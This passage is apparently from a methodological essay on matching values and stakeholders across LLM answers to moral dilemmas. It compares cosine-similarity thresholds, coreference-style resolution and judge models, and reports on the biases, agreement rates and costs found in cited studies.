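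Huang and colleagues found a difference in the same direction before any clustering. In conversations with Claude, the model's most common value label, "helpfulness", appeared in 23.4% of conversations, while the users' most common, "authenticity", appeared in 3.8%. Dividing the labels' frequencies by the average number of values per conversation gives the ten most common labels about 31% of Claude's value mentions and 12% of the users'. If the users' average excludes conversations in which they stated no values, their share rises to about 27%, which removes most of the difference. The comparison is also uneven, because the researchers counted implied values for Claude but only explicit ones for users.

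The size of the gap also depends on the measure. Russo and colleagues calculated normalised entropy for each dilemma, which is 0 when all mentions fall on one value and 1 when they are spread evenly. It averaged 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models, a much smaller gap than in the top-ten shares. On 300 new dilemmas not used to build the 60 values, the averages were 0.55 and 0.47.

Models probably use a narrower range of values than people on this forum, but the size of the gap (81.6% versus 35.2%) is less certain than its direction. Recalculating both shares with 30, 60 and 120 clusters, and with the original expressions, would show how much of the gap comes from the merging.

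### Repairs

The calibration set should include hard negatives, which are closely related pairs that people judge different. Researchers can find them by taking each value's nearest neighbours in the other lists and having annotators label those pairs. Reporting the false-match rate for hard negatives separately helps, because a single average would understate the errors in cases where many values concern the same issue, and these are often the contested cases. In an invented example, a threshold accepts 20% of hard negatives and 0.5% of unrelated pairs. The overall false-match rate is about 2.5% if hard negatives make up a tenth of the pairs judged different, and about 6.4% if they make up three tenths.

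Attaching a short definition to each label makes some differences explicit. "Transparency: telling people what is done with their records" is harder to confuse with "privacy: keeping records from people who don't need them". Definitions can also separate two meanings of the same label. Sanderson and colleagues point out that transparency can mean disclosing how a system works or telling users that they are dealing with one. However, definitions can raise the cosine because they share words, here "people" and "records", as can the explanations that models write for their values. Definitions may help annotators and judge models more than the embedding model, and researchers should test them on the hard negatives before using them in the score.

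Mapping each item to a fixed taxonomy prevents chains, because every item is compared with a category instead of with other items. But it also fixes the breadth of the categories in advance, and a category can merge values that a study wants to keep separate. For example, the 2019 review of guidelines put fairness, equality, equity and inclusion under one code. People also find the mapping difficult, as the modest agreement in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* suggests.

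Very broad categories can lose information that affects the verdict. Russo and colleagues' value profiles reduced the average difference between models' and people's verdicts from 22 percentage points to 8, but profiles built from six moral foundations brought no improvement. The study tested prompting, so it is only indirect evidence about matching.

If no single breadth is clearly right, researchers can report several. Huang and colleagues grouped their values into 266 clusters, then 26, then 5, so a reader can see both "patient autonomy" and the broad category above it. For agreement between runs, each level needs its own baseline from lists about other cases, as in this invented example:

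| Level | F1, same case | F1, other cases | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| 60 values | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 5 broad categories | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.33 |

The five categories give the highest raw agreement and the lowest corrected agreement, because almost any two moral lists will mention most of them.

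## Matching stakeholders

Two stakeholder mentions are the same if they refer to the same person or group, whatever words they use, whereas two value statements are the same if they express the same concern. "Michael", "your brother" and "the patient" can all refer to one man, although the phrases alone don't show this. "The patient" and "the patient's family" are different parties, but they share most of their wording, so their cosine similarity is likely to be high.

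Linguists call it coreference when expressions refer to the same thing. Novák, Konopík and colleagues (2026), in *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution*, give the example of "Beethoven", "the German composer" and "he". Coreference overlaps with paraphrase, but *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) describes pairs that readers can link only if they know which time or place the speaker means. "The patient" also depends on context. It means the driver in the bus case and someone else in another case, so two lists about different cases can contain identical mentions but share no stakeholder.

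### How stakeholder matches go wrong

| Source of error | Example | Likely error at a threshold | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| a name and a role | Michael / your brother | missed match | same, if the case shows it |
| a person and that person's relatives | the patient / the patient's family | false match | different |
| a group and a member | the night-shift nurses / the nurse | false match | different, but linked |
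| nested groups | hospital employees / the night-shift nurses | false match | different, but linked |
| two people with one role | the buyer's lawyer / the seller's lawyer | false match | different |
| present and future people | current patients / future patients | false match | different |
| an organisation and its people | the hospital / the hospital's managers | false match | usually different |
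| several parties in one item | the nurse and the hospital / the nurse | either | split the item first |

Even a shared name doesn't guarantee a match. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) compares records of people and companies from sanctions lists and similar sources. Two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons are both called Khalid Mehmood. They have different fathers and national ID numbers, but a rule-based matching program gave the pair a score of 0.98, close to the maximum. The two lawyers in a house sale pose the same problem, especially if the entry in both lists is just "the lawyer".

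Organisations are harder to match because people often use the name of one thing to mean another. *Code Book for the Annotation of Diverse Cross-Document Coreference of Entities* (2023), a set of rules for news articles, treats "the White House" and "the US president" as nearly identical rather than identical. *Semantically Constrained Multilayer Annotation* (2019) likewise separates a committee from its members. The difference matters in moral cases, since a hospital might pay compensation while its managers lose their jobs. But in an answer such as "management must investigate", "management" may just mean the hospital, so annotators need to read the sentence.

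One person can also have two roles. A doctor who is also the patient's sister is one stakeholder, because one person bears the consequences, but she may have conflicting duties. It makes sense to count her once and record both roles.

Whether differences in time matter depends on the purpose. *An Annotated Dataset of Coreference in English Literature* (2019) gives an example from a Hawthorne novel, where "the House of the Seven Gables" and "the old Pyncheon House" refer to the same building at different times. Ignoring the difference is reasonable there, but matching current patients with future patients would be a mistake because their interests can conflict.

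### Resolving mentions before comparing them

Researchers can avoid most of these errors by working out whom each mention refers to before they compute any similarities:

1. List the parties in the case text, with every name and description the text gives them.
2. Split any item that names several parties.
3. Assign each mention to a party on the list, using the case and the sentence the mention came from.
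4. Record whether the party is an individual, a group or an organisation, what role it has, and how the decision affects it.
5. Count mentions of one party as the same and mentions of different parties as different. Note when one party is part of another.
6. Use embeddings only for mentions that remain unresolved, such as "society" in a case that never mentions it. Compare groups only with groups, and individuals only with individuals.

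Splitting an entry that names two stakeholders is usually simple. *Semantically Constrained Multilayer Annotation* gives "A and B" one referent for each party and a third for the two together. A stakeholder list rarely needs the joint referent, although a couple deciding whether to adopt may have an interest as a couple. Rubric criteria need splitting too, since Zhu and Lazar found that a single criterion written by a philosopher often covered several considerations.

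A language model can do some of this work. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), a system for teaching ethics in groups, has a model summarise each stakeholder that students propose and label it direct, indirect or excluded. The prompt also includes an instruction to split answers that name several stakeholders. Two other instructions would be risky for matching: to group "similar" stakeholders, which could merge a patient with the patient's family, and to make up a stakeholder's relation to the product if the student didn't give one. For matching, a missing relation should stay blank.

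The same stakeholder can appear in two runs for different reasons. A nurse might appear in one because she could lose her job, and in another because she needs treatment for addiction. She is the same stakeholder in both, so a study of what is at stake for her needs a separate label for the stake.

*FIRME* (2026), a system that organises information about investors, also starts by matching entities by identifiers, names and known aliases. In one test, this left 5,610 entities unresolved. A language model then scored each of these against known entities of the same type. The researchers tried thresholds of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and chose 0.8 as a compromise between precision and the number of matches. Two annotators each checked 100 accepted matches per threshold, which measures precision but not how many true matches the system rejected.

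The 0.8 threshold applies to a language model's ratings, so it would not carry over to cosine similarities. A cosine threshold for unresolved mentions should be based on human judgments of unresolved pairs, because the easier pairs have already been removed.

### A worked case

Suppose Michael is in hospital after an operation. One night he sees a nurse taking painkillers from the ward's supply. He tells you, his sister, and asks you not to report it. Two runs of a model list these stakeholders:

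- **First run:** Michael; the nurse; other patients; the hospital; society.
- **Second run:** the patient; the patient's family; the night-shift nurses; the nurse and the hospital; the general public.

The table shows invented cosines for six of the 25 pairs. The others are all below 0.70.

| First run | Second run | Cosine (invented) | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| the nurse | the night-shift nurses | 0.84 | different, but linked |
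| the hospital | the nurse and the hospital | 0.80 | same, after splitting |
| other patients | the patient | 0.78 | different |
| the nurse | the nurse and the hospital | 0.76 | same, after splitting |
| society | the general public | 0.72 | same |
| Michael | the patient | 0.30 | same |

Greedy one-to-one matching at a threshold of 0.70 finds four matches, so F1 is 0.80. But it pairs the nurse with her colleagues and the other patients with Michael, and it misses Michael himself.

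Resolving the mentions first gives a different set of matches:

| Party | Kind | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael | individual | yes | yes |
| the nurse | individual | yes | yes |
| the hospital | organisation | yes | yes |
| other patients | group | yes | no |
| Michael's family | group | no | yes |
| the night-shift nurses | group | no | yes |
| the public | group | yes | yes |

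Only the last row needed an embedding. The runs have four parties in common. The first list has five parties and the second has six, so precision is 4/6 (0.67), recall is 4/5 (0.80) and F1 is 0.73.

The two F1 scores are fairly close, but with thresholding, both answers would count as having considered the other patients, even though the second left them out. This omission may be the second answer's most serious fault, since those patients could go without pain relief or be in the care of an impaired nurse.

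The case also leaves open whether "you" are a stakeholder. Neither list includes you, though you belong to Michael's family. The rules should specify whether the decision-maker counts, because some prompts ask models to describe that person separately.

### Groups and their members

The nurse and the night-shift nurses have different interests. She could lose her job, while her colleagues could come under suspicion. A pair like this should count as different by default, with a note that one is part of the other. The note works like the "near" label for values, so researchers can calculate the results with such pairs counted either as different or as matches.

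Whether a broad group covers a narrow one depends on the study. "Hospital employees" includes the night-shift nurses, but someone who uses the phrase in an answer may not have thought of them. *ECHO* (2025), a method for anticipating harms from AI, lists both "patient" and "marginalized patient groups" as stakeholders in a medical diagnosis case. Counting the first as covering the second would defeat the purpose of listing them separately. A study that measures only whether an answer leaves anyone out entirely could reasonably count it. Counting a narrow group as covering a broad one is harder to justify, because an answer that mentions only the night-shift nurses leaves out the other employees.

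Any rule that counts a broad group as covering narrower ones needs an exception for "the public". Everyone in the case belongs to the public, so without the exception, an answer that named only the public would appear to cover everyone affected.

Partial credit is possible when a group's members are known. *Stay Together* (2021) represents a plural mention as a set, such as {Mary, Jane}, and gives credit for each member that a system finds. *Scoring Coreference Chains with Split-Antecedent Anaphors* (Paun, Yu and colleagues, 2022) extends the standard coreference scores to such mentions. If one list names Michael's parents and the other names only his mother, the second would get half credit. This doesn't work for groups whose members nobody can list, such as future patients or the public.

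### Scoring the groups

Researchers can test a matching method by having people group the mentions by party and comparing the method's groups with theirs. *NIdent*, a collection of news articles, is a useful model. According to *Piecing Together Cross-Document Coreference Resolution Datasets* (2026), its annotators saw each group's name and the context of each mention when they decided whether groups of mentions from different articles referred to the same thing.

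For two lists, precision and recall on pairs are usually enough, but with many runs, pair counts give too much weight to the parties that models name most often. A party that appears once in each of 20 runs produces 190 pairs, while one that appears in five runs produces 10.

Coreference research usually averages the F1 scores of three measures. MUC counts the links needed to join the mentions in each group, which is one fewer than the number of mentions. CEAF-e pairs the method's groups with the human groups one to one and gives each party equal weight, so it is useful for checking how well a method handles rarely named stakeholders. B³ scores each mention and averages the results. If M(i) is the method's group for mention i, H(i) is the human group and N is the number of mentions, then

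$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{|M(i) \cap H(i)|}{|M(i)|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{|M(i) \cap H(i)|}{|H(i)|}$$

After splitting, the hospital case has 11 mentions. Suppose a threshold method groups "the patient" with "other patients" and the night-shift nurses with both mentions of the nurse, leaves Michael unmatched, and gets the rest right. The table compares this method with one that matches nothing.

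| F1 | Threshold method | No matches at all |
|---|---|---|
| MUC | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| B³ | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| CEAF-e | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Average | 0.77 | 0.47 |

A method that merges no mentions scores 0.78 on B³, because each mention still counts as correctly grouped with itself and three of the 11 have no match. B³ is a poor choice as the only score for short lists.

The main score in Novák and colleagues' competition excludes entities mentioned only once. Stakeholder studies should include them, because they are the parties that only one answer named, and the comparison is often done to find them.

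### What studies of stakeholders have measured

No published study appears to match two free-text lists of stakeholders and check the matches against human judgments. Searching for one is also confusing because "stakeholder" has several meanings. In *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations* (Rystrøm, Burgos-Thorsen and colleagues, 2026), the stakeholders are the experts whose judgments are used to test the embeddings. In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025), they are people and organisations that could prevent a harm, rather than those it affects.

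*Narration-of-Thought* comes closest to matching stakeholders, but it only counts them. Two judge models counted the distinct parties in answers to everyday moral dilemmas. With an ordinary step-by-step prompt, 15% to 31% of answers named at most one party, depending on the model. When the prompt explicitly asked for stakeholders, about 1% or less did.

The judges gave the same count for only 55.7% of 3,726 answers, but most disagreements were small, so their weighted kappa was 0.72. No people checked the counts. The finding that the prompt increases the number of stakeholders is still fairly convincing because a third judge model found the same pattern in a smaller sample, with an average of 5.1 stakeholders with the prompt and 3.1 without it.

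Counts don't show whether two answers name the same parties. In one example, the ordinary prompt produced an answer about "the team member", while the other prompt produced an answer that named six parties, including Maya, the team and the customers. Maya is the team member, so the answers share a stakeholder that a comparison of wording would probably miss. The count of six also treats Maya and her team as separate parties, which another judge might not do.

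Other studies avoid list matching in different ways:

- *MoReBench* (2025), the source of Zhu and Lazar's dilemmas, asks models to consider all affected parties. A judge model then decides whether the answer meets each criterion in a rubric, so a party that the rubric omits earns no credit.
- *LLM Driven Processes to Foster Explainable AI* (2025) has a judge model rate stakeholder coverage out of 12. The human analysis scored 11 and the models averaged 11.5, which leaves little room to tell good lists apart.
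- The *ECHO* researchers had GPT-4 suggest stakeholders and reduced its long list to four per case themselves.
- *Stakeholder Suite* (2025) finds the participants in public debates with a standard tool for recognising names. The researchers relied on earlier tests of this kind of tool and evaluated only the later steps of their own system.

The most relevant figure for human agreement comes from *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), which turns policy documents into rules that software can check. Two people independently recorded which actors each rule covered, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) averaged 0.63 across five sets of documents. They agreed better on whether a passage contained a rule at all, with a kappa of 0.83. Even careful readers therefore sometimes disagree about who is involved, although extracting actors from a policy is a different task from matching two lists.

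### Evidence from entity matching and coreference

Entity matching means deciding whether two records describe the same person, organisation or thing. Smith and colleagues tested it on pairs that professional analysts had mostly labelled by hand. A rule-based program found 99% of the true matches, but its precision was 84%. GPT-4o reached 99% on both measures.

These results look better than they would on stakeholder lists, because 77% of the test pairs were true matches. A program that always answered "same" would get an F1 of 0.87. Based on the published error counts, GPT-4o wrongly accepted about 4% of the non-matching pairs and the rule-based program about 62%. In the hospital case, only four of the 30 pairs match after splitting, so precision would fall to about 80% at GPT-4o's error rates. It might be higher, since the non-matching pairs in the test were unusually hard and shared features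 such as a name or nationality.

Smith and colleagues' prompt tells the model to look for conflicts between records instead of similarities, and not to treat missing information as a difference. This is good advice for comparing "Michael" with "the patient". But the prompt also makes "same" the default answer, which suits records that already look alike. Most pairs across two stakeholder lists refer to different stakeholders, and labels like "the nurse" and "the public" lack details, such as birth dates, that could show a conflict. The default would be safer once the case text has narrowed down the possible matches.

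Coreference systems do something closer to using a case to work out whom each mention refers to. In the 2026 competition described by Novák and colleagues, which covered 27 datasets in 19 languages, the best system scored 77.1 out of 100 and the best fine-tuned language model scored 74.3. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was given instructions and examples but no extra training, scored 46.2, below the 54.5 of a much older baseline system.

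That is a reason not to assume that any language model can resolve mentions reliably, but it probably understates how well one would do on stakeholders. The systems also had to find the mentions, including pronouns and subjects that some languages leave out, and Haiku was much worse at this than the best system. A stakeholder list already supplies the mentions, most moral cases are short, and stronger models are now available. Researchers who use a model for this step should still have people resolve a sample of the same mentions, and the sample should include extra examples of shared roles and nested groups.

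## Adding a second check with a judge model

A judge model can process two items together with their case, so it can identify "the driver" and "the patient" as the same person or detect that two duties differ by a "not". But it needs far more computing per pair than cosine similarity does. A common compromise is to use cosine similarity to select candidate pairs, then use a judge model to determine whether each pair matches. People who look for duplicate records in databases work in much the same way. *In-context Clustering-based Entity Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) describes filtering out clearly dissimilar records, matching the ones that remain, and combining the matches into groups.

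### Choosing a loose first cutoff

The judge never reads a pair that falls below the first cutoff, so the second stage can't recover a match that the first one drops. If the cutoff lets through a share r₁ of the true matches, and the judge recognises a share r₂ of those, then

$$\text{recall} = r_1 \times r_2$$

If the first cutoff keeps 66% of the true matches, even a perfect judge can't raise recall above 66%. That cutoff should therefore be much looser than one used without a judge.

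A weighted calibration sample shows how loose the similarity threshold can be. The table uses the invented study of 10,000 pairs, of which an estimated 745 are the same. It assumes that the judge accepts 90% of the pairs it reads that are the same and 5% of those that are different.

| First cutoff | Pairs the judge reads | Same pairs lost before judging | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
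| none | 10,000 | 0 | 59% | 90% |
| 0.40 | 5,000 | about 0 | 76% | 90% |
| 0.55 | 2,000 | 60 | 90% | 83% |
| 0.70 | 700 | 255 | 98% | 59% |

A cutoff of 0.55 looks best here. It raises precision because it removes thousands of different pairs before they reach the judge, which would have accepted some of them. But a real judge would probably make fewer mistakes on plainly unrelated pairs, so the first two rows likely understate precision.

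A cutoff of 0.40 could lose as many as 150 real matches, not the estimated "about 0", because annotators labelled only 100 of the 5,000 pairs below it. A judge model can narrow this range with little human labelling. If it screens 1,000 random pairs from below the cutoff and a person finds no real match among those it accepts, the upper limit falls to about 15 lost matches, provided the judge rarely misses a real match.

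Another option is to send the judge each item's three nearest neighbours on the other list, whatever their cosines. This should help with very short items such as "honesty", which can have a low cosine even with their true counterparts.

### Zhu and Lazar's three ways of matching

Zhu and Lazar's study is the fullest example for moral lists. Models do fairly badly on *MoReBench* when a judge grades their open-ended answers against the philosophers' rubrics. Zhu and Lazar suspected that the test was at fault, so they asked models to write rubrics too and measured in three ways how much of the philosophers' content the models' rubrics covered.

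The first used cosine similarity alone, on all 500 public cases. It put the criteria into a common frame, embedded them with text-embedding-3-large, and merged criteria on the same side whose similarity was above 0.70. This reduced the philosophers' 11,450 criteria to 4,787 "concepts", 46.5% of which had no model concept with a similarity of 0.70 or above.

The second used only a judge, on 100 random cases. GPT-OSS-120B read one human criterion and a model's whole rubric, then gave a yes-or-no answer on whether the rubric contained the same underlying point. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rubrics captured 83.6% of the human content, GPT-5.4's captured 88.0%, and Claude Opus 4.6's captured 89.0%.

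The third used both stages, also on 100 random cases. Zhu and Lazar selected candidate pairs by cosine similarity, then gave GPT-5.4 each pair with the dilemma and both rubrics to label as "matched", "nearby" or "none". They kept the pairs labelled "matched" or "nearby", which gave 5,181 pairs across 11 models.

It is tempting to compare the first two results and conclude that cosine overlooks about a third of the shared content. But the comparison isn't clean:

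| | Cosine alone | Judge alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | all 500 | 100 at random |
| Human items | merged concepts, counted equally | single criteria, weighted by importance |
| Model items | 11 models' rubrics, apparently pooled | one model's rubric at a time |
| Test | one concept close enough to another | the same point somewhere in the whole list |
| Result | 53.5% covered | 83.6% to 89.0% covered |

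Pooling should have helped cosine matching, since each human concept could match a concept in any of 11 models' rubrics. Merging could have favoured either method, and the weights may have favoured the judge if models tend to include the most important points.

The two methods that used a judge also disagree with each other. For Claude Opus 4.6, the two-stage method confirmed 544 pairs. A hundred human rubrics contain about 2,290 criteria on average, so those pairs can cover at most about 24% of them. The yes-or-no judge put coverage at 89.0% on what seem to be the same cases. The pair count appears to leave out criteria with negative weights, but that would explain only part of the difference. The first stage may have dropped many good pairs (the paper doesn't give its cutoff), GPT-5.4 may have been stricter, or GPT-OSS-120B may have been too generous.

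The judge may be too lenient. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model, scored 86.2% on the yes-or-no test, higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro. A judge that looks for one point among 20 or more criteria has many chances to find something close enough. Another possible explanation, which Zhu and Lazar believe, is that small models are good at listing considerations. Giving the judge a rubric for a different dilemma would show how often it answers yes when it shouldn't.

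### What the judge confirmed below 0.70

The 5,181 pairs show how the judge's decisions relate to cosine similarity. For each pair, Zhu and Lazar also had GPT-OSS-120B check whether the same response met both criteria.

| Cosine | Confirmed pairs | Human criterion met | Model criterion met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 and above | 275 | 89.1% | 93.1% |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 792 | 84.2% | 90.5% |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 2,391 | 80.5% | 88.4% |
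| 0.60 to 0.70 | 1,400 | 80.4% | 89.5% |
| below 0.60 | 323 | 78.6% | 90.7% |

A third of the confirmed pairs (1,723) score below 0.70, so a threshold there would have missed them. If the judge was right, the true share of matches below 0.70 is probably higher, because pairs below the first cutoff were never sent to the judge. The paper doesn't report how many pairs the judge rejected in each band, so the table can't show how many false matches a threshold of 0.70 would have let in.

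It is uncertain whether the judge was right. The total includes "nearby" pairs, which the labelling guide would class as "near", not "same", and the paper doesn't count them separately. In one confirmed pair, with a cosine of 0.553, the human criterion requires a response to show how its conclusion follows from earlier considerations, while the model's requires it to explain how competing considerations weigh against each other. Many people would call those different. Nobody checked the matches against human labels, so it is unknown how many of the 1,723 pairs are like this.

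A high cosine doesn't guarantee that two criteria are the same either. In one case, a student wants to bring a German shepherd to college. The philosopher's criterion requires an honest assessment of whether a small dormitory room is suitable and humane for a large, active dog. The model's criterion requires the response to consider the dog's welfare and whether campus life suits it. The cosine is 0.882 and GPT-5.4 confirmed the match, but the same response failed the philosopher's criterion and passed the model's.

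Of the 5,181 pairs, 887 (17%) received different verdicts. If the two verdicts in a pair were unrelated, they would differ about 25% of the time (0.814 × 0.106 + 0.186 × 0.894, from the overall rates at which responses met each kind of criterion). This is a concern because GPT-5.4's instructions defined "matched" as two criteria that would lead to the same scoring adjustment. Some of the disagreement must come from inconsistency in GPT-OSS-120B, and some from the "nearby" pairs. Still, a match is much stronger evidence that two criteria concern the same point than that they require the same thing.

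Zhu and Lazar instead point to the philosophers' wording. In 651 of the 887 pairs, the response failed the human criterion but passed the model's, which they attribute to extra conditions such as "honestly". They had GPT-5.4 rewrite human criteria that it considered too narrow, with Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewing the changes. This altered 44% of the criteria and raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3. For example, a criterion about leaving a therapist with an unclear path forward became one about the practical implications of declining medication in general. The rise is unsurprising because broader criteria are easier to meet, but they would also match more items on any other list.

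### Counting the points that only one side made

To compare missing points, Zhu and Lazar instead had GPT-5.4 read both full rubrics without seeing the cosine results, and they counted a point as unique only if both methods agreed. The judge can therefore find a match that cosine similarity missed, but it can't restore a unique point lost to a false cosine match above 0.70.

This produced the 5,748 model-only and 2,542 human-only points, a ratio of 2.26 to 1. The 100 cases were those with the most human-only candidates by cosine similarity, so the researchers expect a higher ratio on the full set.

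However, most of the models' surplus is about how to reason. Another model sorted the points by type, and 2,559 of the model-only points fell under practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, compared with 542 of the human-only points. Epistemic humility accounted for 829 model-only points and 285 human-only points. Without those two categories, the ratio of model-only to human-only points falls to about 1.4. For consequences, harms and benefits, the philosophers had slightly more unique points than the models (917 compared with 878). A study of which values a model overlooks would do better to report these categories separately than to give a single ratio.

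### Agreement with people

Judge models are very good at deciding whether two short factual answers are equivalent. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* by Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), a model with only 1.7 billion parameters compared answers to maths problems with a reference answer, and its agreement with a rule-based checker was 0.97 on a kappa-like scale. On science and general-knowledge questions, recent models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. But those questions have one correct answer, while the labelling rules determine whether privacy and confidentiality count as the same value.

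Agreement is lower when the judge has to sort free-form answers by meaning. *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) had judges sort lists of five answers into groups and score each list based on the grouping. On 100 lists, the judges' scores exactly matched the score agreed by two experts 66% of the time and were within one point of it 91% of the time.

Wullschleger and colleagues ran the most relevant test, a direct comparison of judge models with embeddings. They used chest X-rays that several radiologists had described in free text and labelled from a fixed list. They estimated the radiologists' kappa from the free text and compared it with the kappa from the labels. An embedding model's estimates were off by 0.197 on average. The judge model Qwen3.5-9B was off by 0.061 when it wrote out a probability that one text implied the other, but by 0.344 when the researchers calculated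 that probability from the model's internal scores for "yes" and "no". For skin images, the same embedding model (0.053) did slightly better than Qwen3.5-9B with either method (0.076).

So a judge isn't necessarily more accurate than an embedding, and the method used to read its answer can matter more than the choice between the two. In separate tests with medical terms, though, the embedding models made considerably larger errors when the non-matching terms were closely related or one was a broader version of the other. Most other methods, including the judges, did not. This is the best evidence for adding a judge, because moral lists often contain related and nested values.

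Judges can also be too lenient. In *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026), GPT-5.6 compared 60 pairs of reasoning traces in English and Chinese, using the same rubric as human annotators. It matched the annotators' majority label only 42% of the time and never chose "substantially different", even for pairs that every annotator had put in that category. Reasoning traces are much longer than value statements, but a moral study with three labels should check that its judge uses all of them.

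### Item order and prompt wording

Sameness is symmetric, so swapping the two items should never change the judge's verdict. The closest measurement is for contradiction, which is also symmetric. In *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025), models changed their verdict on 49 of 495 contradictory pairs, about 10%, when the sentences were swapped.

Order matters much more when a judge picks the better of two answers than when it decides whether two items are the same. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found that four families of older open models reversed their choice in 55.4% of pairs when the answers were swapped. This figure probably overstates the problem for a judge of sameness, which doesn't have to pick a winner. Running each pair in both orders takes twice as many judge calls, but it shows which verdicts change with the order, and a person can then review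 those pairs.

Prompt wording is harder to control. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested paraphrases of judge prompts that people had rated as setting much the same task, and found low consistency between the resulting verdicts. Zhu and Lazar's prompts differ in substance as well. Under the prompt for unique points, a criterion isn't unique if the other rubric has a counterpart on even some of five dimensions, such as the people involved or the harms at stake. This loose standard of sameness would give different totals from a prompt based on the labelling guide.

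The prompt should also not reveal that another method has proposed the match. Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026), in *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, had three models judge whether database entries referred to the same thing. When the judges were shown another system's decision and asked whether it was justified, they scored a correct decision above an incorrect one in anywhere from 12% to 87% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. When they were shown no decision and asked directly about the match, they separated matches from non-matches almost perfectly on some datasets. They still struggled with near-identical names. For example, one judge was fairly confident that the 2001 film *The Fast and the Furious* and the whole film series were the same entity.

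For moral lists, it is safer to have the judge model label each pair of items as same, near or different without giving it their cosine similarity. Including some pairs from below the cutoff ensures that the judge isn't given only plausible matches.

Researchers still need human labels even when several judges agree. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric without human labels made judges agree more with each other but not more with people. Researchers can compare the judges with the human labels in the calibration set, using some pairs to choose the prompt and others to test it.

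### Consistency across three items

If A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A should also be the same as C. A judge that reads one pair at a time can break this rule. For example, it might match "privacy" with "confidentiality" and "confidentiality" with "keeping the diagnosis secret", but not "privacy" with "keeping the diagnosis secret".

No study appears to have measured how often judges do this for short texts. The available figures concern preferences, where a violation means preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Violations can also cluster in particular documents. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) found at least one such cycle in between a third and a half of the documents, depending on the judge, and in the worst document nearly a third of all triples formed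 a cycle.

The test is easy to run on lists from three or more runs. Researchers take triples of items, have the judge compare all three pairs, and count the triples with exactly two "same" verdicts. Even a judge that misses only 5% of true matches, at random, will give exactly two "same" verdicts on about 14% of the triples that share one meaning (3 × 0.05 × 0.95²). "Near" verdicts don't belong in this test, because two narrow values can both be near a broad one without being near each other.

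An inconsistent triple also points to a likely error. *TransClean* (2025) uses such inconsistencies to find false matches between records from several sources. The method can't detect a judge that is consistently wrong, for example one that always treats honesty and transparency as the same.

### Judges that assess their own family's lists

Judges favour text from their own model family when they assess quality:

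- In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked their own family's medical answers 1.27 places higher, out of eight, than other judges ranked the same answers.
- Awuni and colleagues found that a family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from their own family's judge than from the others.
- Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied yes-or-no verdicts on criteria that a program could check. When an output failed a criterion, a judge could be over 50% more likely to pass it wrongly if the output was its own. A majority vote among five families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

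Deciding whether two items match is a different task, and a bias could go in either direction. A judge might match more paraphrases when its own model family wrote them, which would make that family look more consistent. Or it might separate those items more finely and label more points as unique.

GPT-5.4 was both a judge and a rubric writer in Zhu and Lazar's study, and it had the highest ratio of model-only to human-only points, at 4.44. The next highest was 2.88. The length of GPT-5.4's rubrics seems to explain this better than favouritism does, though only a second judge could settle the question. In another random sample of 100 cases, GPT-5.4 averaged 36 criteria per case, while the other ten models averaged 23 to 30 and the philosophers 23. Dividing the model-only counts by these lengths suggests that about 20% of GPT-5.4's criteria were unique, compared with 16% to 23% for the other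 models.

Awuni and colleagues explain that it is better to make that comparison by keeping the lists fixed and changing the judge. Comparing one judge's verdicts on its own family with its verdicts on other families mixes bias with real differences between the families. If GPT-5.4 and a judge from another family find equally many matches in GPT-5.4's lists, relative to how many each finds in the other lists, family bias is unlikely to explain the result.

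### Cost, and when to drop cosine

Ravideshik and Kejriwal paid $577 for 153,000 judge calls of about 1,560 tokens each, or roughly 0.4 cents per call, averaged over cheap and expensive models. Value statements need shorter prompts unless the case is long. At that price:

| Task | Pairs | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| two lists of eight values, one case | 64 | $0.24 |
| the same for 100 cases | 6,400 | $24 |
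| a baseline from every pair of different cases | 633,600 | $2,400 |
| every pair among the 3,307 labels in *Values in the Wild* | 5.5 million | $21,000 |

A sample of case pairs is enough for the baseline. Wullschleger and colleagues estimated chance agreement by shuffling one annotator's texts two or three times. Three shuffles of 100 cases would take 19,200 calls and cost about $72.

Smaller judges cost less, and their errors may be tolerable. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) compared how accurately judges with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters decided whether answers were equivalent. Their accuracy differed by 1.4% on average, and the smaller judge was more likely to reject unusual rewordings. For moral lists, that would mean missing pairs such as "duty to tell the truth" and "honesty", which the judge is meant to recover.

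For a typical comparison of two runs on a few hundred cases, the judge should replace cosine altogether if it makes fewer errors than the calibrated threshold on human-labelled pairs. At that scale, using cosine as a first stage saves only tens of dollars and loses some matches. The judge is especially suited to stakeholder lists because it can use the case to identify the people. Cosine is still the practical choice for sorting thousands of labels or searching for candidates across many cases. It is also the better choice if the judge fails the test against human labels, in which case people should read the doubtful pairs.

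## Testing whether the conclusion depends on the embedding model

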